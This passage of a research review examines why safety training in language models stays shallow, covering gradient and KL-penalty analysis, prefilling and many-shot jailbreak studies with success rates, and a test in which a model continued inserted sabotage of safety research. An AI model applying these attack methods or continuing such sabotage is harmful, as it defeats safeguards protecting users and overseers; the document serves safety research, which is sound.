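The second quantity in the covariance is the score function, which gives the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more probable. The covariance is taken over the possible next tokens, with the preceding text held fixed. Changes in expected harm at other positions drop out of the term because those at earlier tokens are already fixed, and those at later tokens average to zero whichever token the model picks now.

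Training therefore pushes hard at a position only if the choice of token there greatly affects expected harm. Suppose training can adjust the log-odds of the two choices in the example separately. The gradient's size is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.20, for the first choice and 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.033, for the second, so training pushes six times as hard on the opening.

If the first *k* tokens settle the harm score, the next token after that makes no difference to *h*ₜ, so the covariance is zero and later positions add nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such *k* the harm horizon. Real models rarely have a sharp harm horizon, because they give every continuation some probability, including a harmful answer after a refusal. More relevant for these models is Young's proof that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the average squared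 change in expected harm there.

The outer average in the formula is taken over openings that the model itself writes. As the model learns to refuse, it writes fewer harmful openings, so the gradient on the tokens that follow them shrinks, even though those tokens still matter. By the time the example model refuses with probability 0.999, the gradient for the second choice has fallen from 0.033 to about 0.00005, a factor of 700, and the model has all but stopped learning how to behave after a harmful opening.

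### What the ideal model would do

More training might make up for a weak push, so it also matters where training is heading. The reweighting formula behind direct preference optimisation gives the exact solution to Young's objective:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda H(y)}.$$

To find the probability of the next token, add up the probabilities of all complete answers that begin with the text so far plus that token. Then divide by the total for all answers that begin with the text so far. The result is

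$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda H(y)}\mid y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda H(y)}\mid y_{<t}\big]}.$$

If no later token can change the harm score, the two expectations are equal and cancel, so the ideal model's next-token probabilities are exactly the base model's. This holds for every value of λ, so weakening the penalty would not help. It also holds after every opening, including harmful ones that the trained model almost never writes. Young's own result about the solution covers small λ, where divergence at a position is at most proportional to λ² times the average squared change in expected harm.

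The cancellation assumes that the score is already settled. But a longer harmful answer is often worse than a short one because it gives more usable detail, and stopping early would then lower the score. The table gives the ideal solution for the constructed model at λ = 10, with three possible scores for an answer that begins harmfully and then stops. In every case, refusing at the start scores 0 and a finished harmful answer scores 1.

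| Score for stopping after a harmful opening | Ideal model refuses at the start | Ideal model stops after a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as bad as finishing) | 99.99% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 0 (harmless) | 89.5% | 99.9% |

The penalty on drift is the same in every row. If stopping early earns no credit, the ideal model completes harmful answers as readily as the base model does. If it earns half credit, the ideal model usually recovers. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well they are optimised, but this follows only when the score doesn't depend on what happens after the opening.

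Experiments are needed to tell whether real scores behave like the first row. Young acknowledges that a reward model can have a harm horizon as an artefact of its training data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in general preference data. They cut the answers in three datasets to their opening portions, trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested how often the models scored the better of two answers higher. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% with full answers, 76.4% with the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% with the first 25%. On another, keeping only the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

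These datasets mostly concern the general quality of answers, and 40% of an answer is far more than a few tokens. The results show that the preference signal is concentrated early in the answer, but not that it ends as early as the shift in safety does. Still, they make it plausible that a late recovery raises a reward model's score only a little, particularly if the model's training data contains few such recoveries.

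### What the penalty charges for deep safety

Suppose safety training raises the constructed model's chance of refusing at the start from 0.3 to 0.999, and deeper training also raises its chance of stopping after a harmful opening from 0.05 to 0.99. The penalty on each change depends on which model's answers the divergence is averaged over.

| Change | Averaged over the aligned model's answers | Averaged over the base model's answers |
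|---|---|---|
| Refusing at the start, 0.3 to 0.999 | 1.20 nats | 4.2 nats |
| Stopping after a harmful opening, 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.003 nats | 2.9 nats |

The second change is large wherever it applies. Immediately after a harmful opening, the deeply trained model is 2.91 nats from the base model in the usual direction and 4.18 nats in the other. The usual direction weights this distance by how often the aligned model writes such an opening, which is only once in a thousand answers, so 2.91 falls to 0.003. The other direction weights it by how often the base model does, which is in seven answers out of ten, so 4.18 falls only to 2.9.

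The usual penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, as in the first column. By that measure, deep safety adds about a quarter of one per cent to the penalty for learning to refuse, so the penalty does little to discourage it. Young argues that deeper alignment needs more total divergence and may therefore reduce capability somewhat. Deeper alignment does diverge more along harmful answers, but the penalty gives that divergence little weight. Young notes in an appendix that the KL term averages over the model's own answers, whereas a training term for recovery would average over openings an attacker might supply.

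In the second column, the penalty is about 70% larger for deep safety than for shallow safety. Shenfeld and colleagues use this direction of the KL divergence in their forgetting law. If the new task were refusing harmful requests, the law would therefore predict more forgetting from deep safety than from shallow safety.

Because harmful openings are rare, the training objective also provides almost no incentive to learn deep safety once the model refuses at the start. When stopping halves the harm score and β = 0.1, as in one row of the earlier table, learning to refuse at the start improves the objective by 0.56, on a scale where one finished harmful answer counts as 1. Learning to stop after a harmful opening as well improves it by only another 0.0002.

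Training, then, lacks a signal for what follows a harmful opening. The ideal solution therefore leaves the later tokens at the base model's probabilities, because even a weak penalty on drift is enough to keep them there when nothing opposes it. In a real training run, the penalty is probably too weak to matter much, so behaviour after a harmful opening would depend more on where the model started and on side effects of changes at other positions, since all positions share the same parameters.

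The penalty would matter more if developers trained the model to stop partway through harmful answers. Suppose training sometimes starts the constructed model partway into such an answer, so that the penalty applies there in full. Raising the probability of stopping from 0.05 to 0.99 then adds 2.91 nats of drift. At β = 0.1, this subtracts 0.29 from the objective, while harm falls by 0.47 if stopping halves the harm score and by 0.94 if stopping reduces it to zero, so the change is worth making. At β = 0.5, it would subtract 1.46, which is more than either reduction in harm, and training would produce a smaller change. A strong penalty can therefore limit deep safety, but only if training rewards deep safety.

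### Shallow without a penalty, deep with one

Results from experiments that remove the penalty, or keep it and change the training signal, are mostly consistent with this analysis. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals using supervised learning with no KL penalty. When they supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful output 75.3% of the time. They trained another copy, also without the penalty, on the same safety data but with part of a harmful answer placed before each refusal. This copy produced harmful output 3.8% of the time in the same test.

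This comparison shows that a model's safety can stay shallow without a penalty on drift, but not how its safety first became shallow, because the chat version had already been through reinforcement learning. Also, half of the training loss came from ordinary instructions, which may have discouraged large changes.

Direct preference optimisation has the KL penalty built into its loss. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted prefilling substantially better when their data included refusals after harmful openings. Without those examples, they became more vulnerable as the supplied opening grew longer. Changing the training data therefore improved resistance even with the penalty in place.

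*SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning with a reward that covers the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, and checks that the two agree on whether a request is safe. Training also included a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 for most model sizes. Divergence from the base model nevertheless stayed high at later tokens on safety data, but low on general data. This is a weak test because the penalty was so small, and the supervised examples of safe reasoning used at the start of training could account for some of the change. Still, training with a penalty can evidently change a model's behaviour well past the opening tokens.

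The explicit penalty may not be the main reason that trained models stay close to their starting points. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning usually caused little forgetting even without a penalty. A model that learns from its own answers changes mainly in how it continues text like those answers. If it usually refuses, few of its answers open harmfully, so training does little to change how it would continue from most harmful openings.

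### When the next token is already predictable

Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow safety to what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue whatever kind of answer it has begun. Under the strict form of their definition, after some position the base model gives each next token in the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, for any small ε. Once an answer has started as a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest, so it learns little from training on the later tokens.

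This happens because supervised training raises the score of the correct token at each position by an amount proportional to one minus that token's current probability. That factor is 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05 and 0.02 for one with probability 0.98. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the later positions' share of the gradient shrinks with the square root of ε. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. For supervised fine-tuning it doesn't require a KL penalty, so it can explain shallow safety in models trained without one.

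Their measurements support the general tendency more than the strict assumption. The base models' next-token probabilities rose, then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the proof establishes almost nothing, because a later token still gets about half of the maximum push. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing. That is reasonable, but it implies that training continues on later tokens and that much of it concerns wording.

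The context in which a token is trained seems to matter at least as much as the size of the gradient. In a dataset of ordinary refusals, every later token follows the start of a refusal. Even a large gradient on those tokens would teach the model how to continue refusing, but not directly how to stop a harmful answer it had already begun.

Direct preference optimisation trains on harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair. But *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* found that models trained this way resisted prefilling less well than models given supervised training on safe answers. Making a harmful answer less probable apparently does not teach a model what to write in its place.

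### Learning that stops too soon

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that safety training begins to change the whole answer but leaves the change incomplete, because the training signal weakens at later positions. They attribute this to two things: later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

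They treat "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at each of the first few positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The most frequent were punctuation and formatting tokens.

This is weak evidence for the theory. By definition, the aligned model assigns a base-favoured token a lower probability than the base model does, so the token shows that the two models differ at that point, but not that training was incomplete. The counts were also highest at the start of answers, where, under the theory, learning is most complete. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta built from an earlier base model, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

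Bach and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model generated text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model scored higher, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerates the existing difference between the two models. The success rate of prefilling with four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of nine benchmarks changed by 1.2 points or less, but the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell by 4.7.

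If the aligned model had been identical to the base model after a harmful opening, there would have been no difference between them to exaggerate. Training had therefore taught the model something useful for recovery, but too weakly for the model to act on it reliably. However, the test covers only short openings. The fifth token of an answer is still close to the positions where safety training changes the model most, and the same method might work less well after 100 tokens of harmful text.

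The result fits poorly with Young's prediction that differences between an aligned model and its base model late in an answer will not make the aligned model more likely to return to a refusal. Young expects some late differences because a network uses the same parameters at every position, and Bach and colleagues did measure a divergence of about 0.5 nats towards the end of the first 20 tokens, down from about 1.8 at the start. But Young's proof shows only that late changes cannot affect a harm score that is already settled. It leaves open whether learning to refuse at the start also makes refusal a little more likely later on.

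### Telling the explanations apart

In all three accounts, most of the training signal falls near the start of an answer, and later behaviour depends largely on the base model. None of them needs the KL penalty to be the main cause. They differ on why the signal weakens. Young says that later tokens no longer affect the harm score, Lyu and colleagues say that the base model can already predict those tokens, and Bach and colleagues say that gradients fade with position. The table lists the results expected under each mechanism. Apart from the last row, these are inferences that none of the studies has tested directly.

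| Change to training | Harm horizon | Autoregressive consistency | Incomplete learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer training on the same refusals | No deeper | Slightly deeper | Deeper |
| Refusals with less predictable later wording | No deeper | More change at later tokens | Little effect |
| Model states its safety decision late in the output | Divergence lasts until the decision | Divergence lasts until the text is predictable | Divergence still fades with position |

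*ShallowDefend* is relevant to the last row. It trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new one. These results fit both the harm horizon and autoregressive consistency, and are evidence against the signal simply decaying with distance from the start.

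Lyu and colleagues also inserted harmful text partway through a refusal. Their model trained to refuse after harmful openings gave harmful output in 18.4% of cases after 25 inserted tokens, compared with 3.8% when the same amount of harmful text came first. They take this as evidence that the tendency to continue matters more than depth. The result only partly supports that, because the same training had lowered the rate for mid-refusal insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%, so much of what the model learned at the start of answers carried over to the middle.

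Almost no studies have varied the penalty while measuring the depth of safety training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident false answers, weakened the penalty in direct preference optimisation by lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05. The model's margin on the first token grew from 3.79 to 4.07, which suggests that a weaker penalty lets training change the start of a response more. But the study measured the margin only on that token and was not about refusals, so it cannot show whether a weaker penalty would make safety deeper.

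A decisive experiment would train copies of one base model with reinforcement learning and vary three things independently: the size of the penalty, including zero; whether some training answers start partway through harmful text; and whether the harm score improves when an answer stops early. Researchers would compare copies that refuse plain harmful requests equally often, since a weaker penalty would also change that rate. They would measure both the divergence from the base model and the probability of returning to a refusal at several points in the same harmful answers, as Young recommends.

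If the penalty causes shallow safety, copies trained with a smaller penalty should recover from harmful openings more often, with nothing else changed. If the missing signal is the cause, reducing the penalty alone should make little difference, but training from harmful openings should make a large one. The size of the penalty should then start to matter among copies that received this training, because it limits how far they can move from the base model.

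## Does harmful behaviour stay within reach once an answer has begun?

The main consequence of shallow safety training is easy to test, whatever the cause of the shallowness. Researchers prefill an aligned model with the start of a harmful answer and check whether the model completes it. Measurements of divergence give only indirect evidence of whether it will.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, the opening tokens of each harmful answer they had used to measure divergence, and let it write the rest. The attack success rate was close to zero with no tokens supplied, 42.1% with five and 57.0% with 40.

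Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the shallow-safety view predicts. But with 40 tokens supplied, the rate was still below the 68.6% that the base model reached with no opening. This may mean safety training still had some effect deep into the answer. Testing the base model with the same openings would show how large that effect was.

Two other well-known attacks exploit the same weakness, although the attacker writes none of the answer. If *x* is the request and *o* an opening, the chance of a harmful answer is

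$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o).$$

Shallow safety training makes a model less likely to begin a compliant answer to a harmful request, but barely changes how likely it is to continue one that has begun. Prefilling supplies the compliant opening, so only the likelihood of continuing matters. Repeated random sampling leaves the request unchanged and relies on the model eventually producing a rare compliant opening. An optimised suffix is text, found by automated search, that the attacker adds to the end of the request. Qi and colleagues point out that the search usually just maximises the probability of an affirmative opening, and the model then continues from there.

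Suppose a model begins to comply once in 1,000 attempts and then finishes the harmful answer 57% of the time (both numbers are invented). Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one complete harmful answer is about 43%. If the model finished only 1% of the time, the chance would be about 1%. Suffix attacks are weaker evidence of shallow safety than prefilling, because the suffix stays in the prompt and may affect later tokens as well as the opening.

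### Fifty open-weight models

Newer models have had much more safety training than Llama-2. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefilling to date. It tested 50 models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

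Each request was tried with 115 prepared openings, five versions for each of 23 strategies. Two classifiers judged the answers without seeing the openings. One rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone do harm, and the other labelled it harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if the first classifier rated the answer at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful.

A strategy counted as successful on a request if any of its five versions succeeded. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7, more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, and only about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. With all 23 strategies combined, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

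Across six large recent models, the most effective opening strategy had an average success rate of 73.7%, while a short, general expression of compliance averaged 19.6%. Recent models therefore often recover from an opening that merely sounds willing, so their safety does not depend entirely on the first few words. But an attacker who can try several openings will usually find one that works.

### Counting one success in 115 attempts

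A success rate over 115 attempts is weak evidence of how often a single attempt works. As an invented example, suppose a model answers a request harmfully 4% of the time without a prefill and 40% of the time with one. Over 115 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 99% without the prefill and almost exactly 100% with it. Over five attempts, the chances are 18% and 92%.

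Judging errors add up in the same way, since one answer wrongly labelled harmful is enough for a request to count as a success. Reporting only the best of 23 strategies also inflates the result slightly, because that strategy may have scored highest partly by chance.

Struppek and colleagues therefore sent each request 115 times with no prefill and calculated the same two rates. For the single-strategy rate, they divided the answers into 23 groups of five and reported the rate for the best group. Repeated attempts, judging errors and luck affect this baseline too, so a large gap between the results with and without prefilling is good evidence that prefilling caused it.

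Without a prefill, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so a combined rate near 100% for that model reflects weak refusals more than the effect of prefilling. The results for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next are more informative because these models refused most reliably without a prefill.

The baseline controls for the number of attempts but not for their variety. Trying 115 different openings explores more possible answers than sending one prompt 115 times, which could explain some of the gap. This affects the single-strategy rates less, so they are the better guide to how vulnerable a model is.

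### Size, reasoning and base models

Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were generally no more resistant to prefilling than smaller ones from the same family. But they measured this with the combined rate, which was close to 100% for most models and left little room for size to make a difference. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models were more vulnerable.

A successful attack is harder to define for reasoning models. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning, most of these models wrote the harmful material in the reasoning, then often returned to refusing in the final answer. The researchers counted such cases as successes because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, and the harmful content was usually well organised. A judge that read only the final answer would have recorded many of these attacks as failures.

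Attacks that placed an opening in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning had a combined success rate of 25%. When the attack bypassed the reasoning stage, the rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 points under almost every strategy. But many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so this loss of capability may not protect anyone.

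An opening tailored to GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 92.2% of requests and avoided most of that loss, lowering the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. A tailored opening also raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from about 32% to 54.8%, and a further change to the attack raised it to 83.8%. Struppek and colleagues say they did little prompt engineering to get these results. Tests with general-purpose openings can therefore make a model look considerably safer than it is.

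The Qwen3 base models had high success rates over 115 attempts even without prefilling, as did most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Prefilling often pushed these rates above 90%. Aligned models under attack therefore have rates similar to those of base models. Prefilling would produce this similarity if it restored the base model's behaviour, but so many attempts would also bring very different models close to 100%.

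### How useful the answers are

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer too vague to help anyone. To check the quality of prefilled answers, Struppek and colleagues compared them with answers from copies of the same models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. For each request, they took the answer the judges rated most helpful, favouring longer ones, and asked GPT-5.2 which of the two was clearer, deeper and more complete.

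For GPT-OSS-120B, the prefilled answer beat the edited model's answer in 86.9% of comparisons. For Qwen3-Next, the edited model's answer won in 85.8% of comparisons for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. Tailored openings raised the prefilled answers' share of wins to 28.5% for the Thinking version. So an attack with a high success rate may still not get everything the model could provide.

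The edited models are close to the "helpful-only" models needed to tell pretrained behaviour from learned helpfulness. The GPT-OSS result suggests that prefilling can leave an assistant's skill at organising an answer largely intact, which would give the attacker more than the base model's behaviour. But editing the weights may have damaged the comparison model, and the comparison did not include a base model.

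Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. They expect that most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary models, but it would fail for a model whose developers had filtered the relevant knowledge out of the pretraining data. The requests were also fairly general, so the results may not hold for specialised technical problems.

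### Prefilling on Claude

The developer of a hosted model decides whether customers can prefill an answer, meaning write the start of it themselves. In 2025 Anthropic still recommended prefilling to skip preambles and enforce formats such as JSON. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, however, outside users generally cannot prefill answers on Claude Opus 4.6 or any later model. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's API reference page, states that trying to prefill on a model without support returns an error.

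The one exception is when a model declines a request after it has begun to answer. The customer may then receive a code that lets a second model continue from the text already written. The code authorises only that one continuation.

Customers can still include complete assistant turns in the conversation they send, even if Claude did not write them. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model restricts some edits to earlier text. The interface checks whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model produced that block. If something has changed, the interface rejects the request by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026.

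Anthropic's pre-release tests cover complete turns. In June 2026 it reported on Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks some of the public version's safeguards. Two investigator models, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself, together ran about 2,900 simulated sessions with each Claude model. A judge model scored the behaviour on a scale where the highest score, 10, is the worst. One measure covered sessions in which the investigator had inserted harmful turns written as if the tested model had produced them. On this measure, Mythos 5 scored about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

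Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6, although it found Sonnet 5 more robust to misuse overall.

The system card includes a related experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models records of an AI research agent that had begun to sabotage safety research, and presented the agent's actions as the model's own. A pre-release version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without such a record, Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research.

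This experiment tested actions during a long task, not answers to harmful questions, and a tendency to continue sabotage may have nothing to do with pretraining. But it shows that a model that never starts a harmful course of action may continue one already under way. The institute warns that this could matter even without an attacker, for instance if a small misaligned action grows into a larger one. It also says that models may never encounter such situations in real use.

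Developers can protect a hosted model with safeguards outside the model itself. Anthropic ran about 440 further misuse sessions per model with its safety classifiers on. Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8. In more than half of the conversations, the classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5 and passed it to Opus 4.8. These results describe the whole hosted system, so they are not evidence that safety in the underlying model is any deeper.

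### When a model can tell that it did not write the text

Prefilling tests assume that a model treats the inserted words as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study with several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. They avoided harmful requests because a model might reject harmful text for its content without recognising that someone else wrote it.

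They used low-stakes choices instead, such as whether a model preferred independent or blockbuster games. From 1,527 questions, they kept those on which a model chose the same option across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model stuck to that position and asked it whether any of its previous text had been inserted.

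Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most effective prompt Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Only four of the models they studied detected insertions better than chance.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. The table gives the share of trials in which Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

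| Where the text was inserted | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. At the start of an answer, where prefilling attacks usually operate, Opus 4.5 often followed text that it could identify as not its own.

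How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to find out what an attacker can extract, the model's awareness that text was inserted is part of its defence, because the attacker's text is inserted too. The test could still understate what an attacker can extract if the tester's openings are clumsy and easier to spot than those of an attacker who imitates the model's style. Awareness is a more serious problem if the test is meant to predict whether a model would recover from a bad start of its own, because the model might reject inserted text that looks foreign but continue the same content if it had written it.

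Some Claude models may have rarely continued the sabotage partly because they recognised that the record was not theirs. In 88% of cases in a similar test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 said that it had not written the misaligned actions. Wang and colleagues could not measure how often the model would wrongly deny writing its own actions in this test, because they had no comparable examples of its own serious misbehaviour.

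Small technical details can also reveal a test. In one experiment, the testing software added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often it attributed the messages to another source.

Using a model's own text creates a different bias. Anthropic found that Claude models were more likely to act destructively when continuing sessions they had produced themselves. It attributes this to having selected those sessions because the model had behaved destructively in them. To reduce the bias, it averaged results over sessions from several Claude models.

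This mainly limits what a low success rate can prove. It doesn't undermine the main result on open-weight models, because awareness would normally make a model less likely to continue, and most of the models that Struppek and colleagues tested continued anyway.

### Control over the opening

Anyone who can write the opening of a model's answer can easily get harmful answers from most current open-weight models, without training the model or editing its weights. This confirms the behavioural part of the argument from shallow safety on far more models than the two pairs whose divergence Qi and colleagues measured.

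The success of prefilling does not confirm that small drift makes models vulnerable to it. Struppek and colleagues did not measure how far any model had moved from its base model, so they could not test whether the models that had moved least were the easiest to prefill. Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B resisted many general openings, and developers can train models specifically to resist prefilling, so post-training does not have to leave a model this vulnerable. A direct test would compare, across many models, how often prefilling succeeds with how far each model diverges from its base model on the same harmful answers.

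When a developer removes prefilling from its interface, the model's weights stay the same. An attacker who controls only the prompt must get the model to produce a compliant opening itself, through sampling, an optimised suffix or some other manipulation of the prompt. That is harder than writing the opening directly, and the developer can guard against it with classifiers and limits on repeated requests. If the weights leaked, though, anyone who had them could use prefilling again.

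The risk remains for a hosted model if its interface lets users write the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported prefilling through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

The restriction on Claude also makes independent testing harder. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 partial harmful answers, but outside researchers generally cannot repeat this test on newer models. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5, the last Opus model before the restriction, on 22 January 2027. Its published score for Mythos 5 is for complete inserted turns, which Anthropic describes as a less powerful technique than partial ones. To show whether its newest models' safety extends past the opening of an answer, Anthropic would need to report how often those models finish a partly written harmful answer with the classifiers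 switched off.

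## Can a long enough prompt bring the behaviour back?

An attacker who cannot write the opening of a model's answer can still write the prompt. Many-shot attacks exploit in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a list of English words with their French translations leads a model to translate the next word. A many-shot prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

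Prefilling supplies the opening of the answer, while a many-shot prompt only makes the model more likely to write a compliant opening itself. The success of many-shot prompts therefore does not follow directly from the finding that the effect of safety training fades after the first few tokens.

### From 5 examples to 256

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had a helpful-only model write hundreds of harmful exchanges, then shuffled them and put them before the real request in a single prompt. On Claude 2.0, released in 2023, five examples had no effect, while 256 consistently produced harmful responses. On requests about subjects such as violence and deception, the harmful response rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

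They also used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make every model they tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the undesirable answers. Giving such answers is much easier than writing usable instructions for a crime, so this result shows how widespread the effect was but not how dangerous it was.

The examples did not have to match the topic of the request, as long as they were varied. Claude 2.0 answered requests about deception when the examples came from all the other categories, but not when they all concerned discrimination. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have the kind of information they are asking for.

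### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack strengthened in a regular way:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side is the negative log-probability of a particular harmful answer, averaged over requests, so it falls as harmful answers become more probable. On the right, *n* is the number of examples. *C* sets how improbable the harmful answer is when there are few examples, and α sets how quickly further examples make it more probable. *K* is the part of the total that remains however many examples the attacker adds. For free text, *K* also reflects the many ways to word an answer, so a high *K* does not prove that a model is safe.

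When *K* is zero, the law gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *C* sets the line's height and α its steepness. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a larger α and so needed fewer examples. Models learned harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, along the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that many-shot attacks use the general mechanisms of in-context learning, and warned that it might be difficult to block the attacks without damaging a model's ability to learn in context.

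Ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised *C* but did not reduce α or noticeably change *K*. Harmful answers became less probable without examples, but each doubling of the number of examples still helped the attacker as much as before. (One caption in the paper says that training lowered the intercept. The plotted curves and the main text show it rising, as it should when harmful answers become less probable.)

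The table gives the number of examples an attacker would need to bring the typical probability of a harmful answer to about 50%, a negative log-probability of 0.7. The values of *C* and α are invented, and *K* is zero.

| *C* | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 160,000 |

Doubling *C* multiplies the required number of examples by 2 to the power 1/α, which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. Halving α has a much larger effect here than doubling *C*. If *K* were above 0.7, no number of examples would be enough.

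Raising *C* can still protect a model whose context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is too short for the attack. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the examples with another kind of attack raised the success rate at every prompt length they tested, so an attacker needs fewer examples.

They also trained models to respond safely to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. These models again had a higher *C* and almost the same α when tested on prompts with up to 30 examples.

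### A theorem about long prompts

A year before these experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had argued that an attacker can always elicit a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+.$$

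The weight *w* is the share of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt *s* changes the odds between the components according to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds of } P_- \text{ after } s \;=\; \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

The attacker builds the prompt from sentences typical of the bad component. The theorem assumes that each such sentence favours that component by more than some fixed amount, *b* nats on average, however much text comes before it. It also assumes that the bad component stays bad after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and the component's average score must never rise above some negative number γ. Under these assumptions, some prompt of

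$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\Big)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε.

The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. With *b* = 2 and ε = 0.1, about 9 sentences are enough if the bad component's share *w* is one in a million, and about 12 if training makes that share a thousand times smaller. By similar reasoning, a fixed safety prompt at the start increases the required length by an amount roughly proportional to the safety prompt's length, and choosing the best of several sampled answers adds only a logarithmic term.

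### Replies to the theorem

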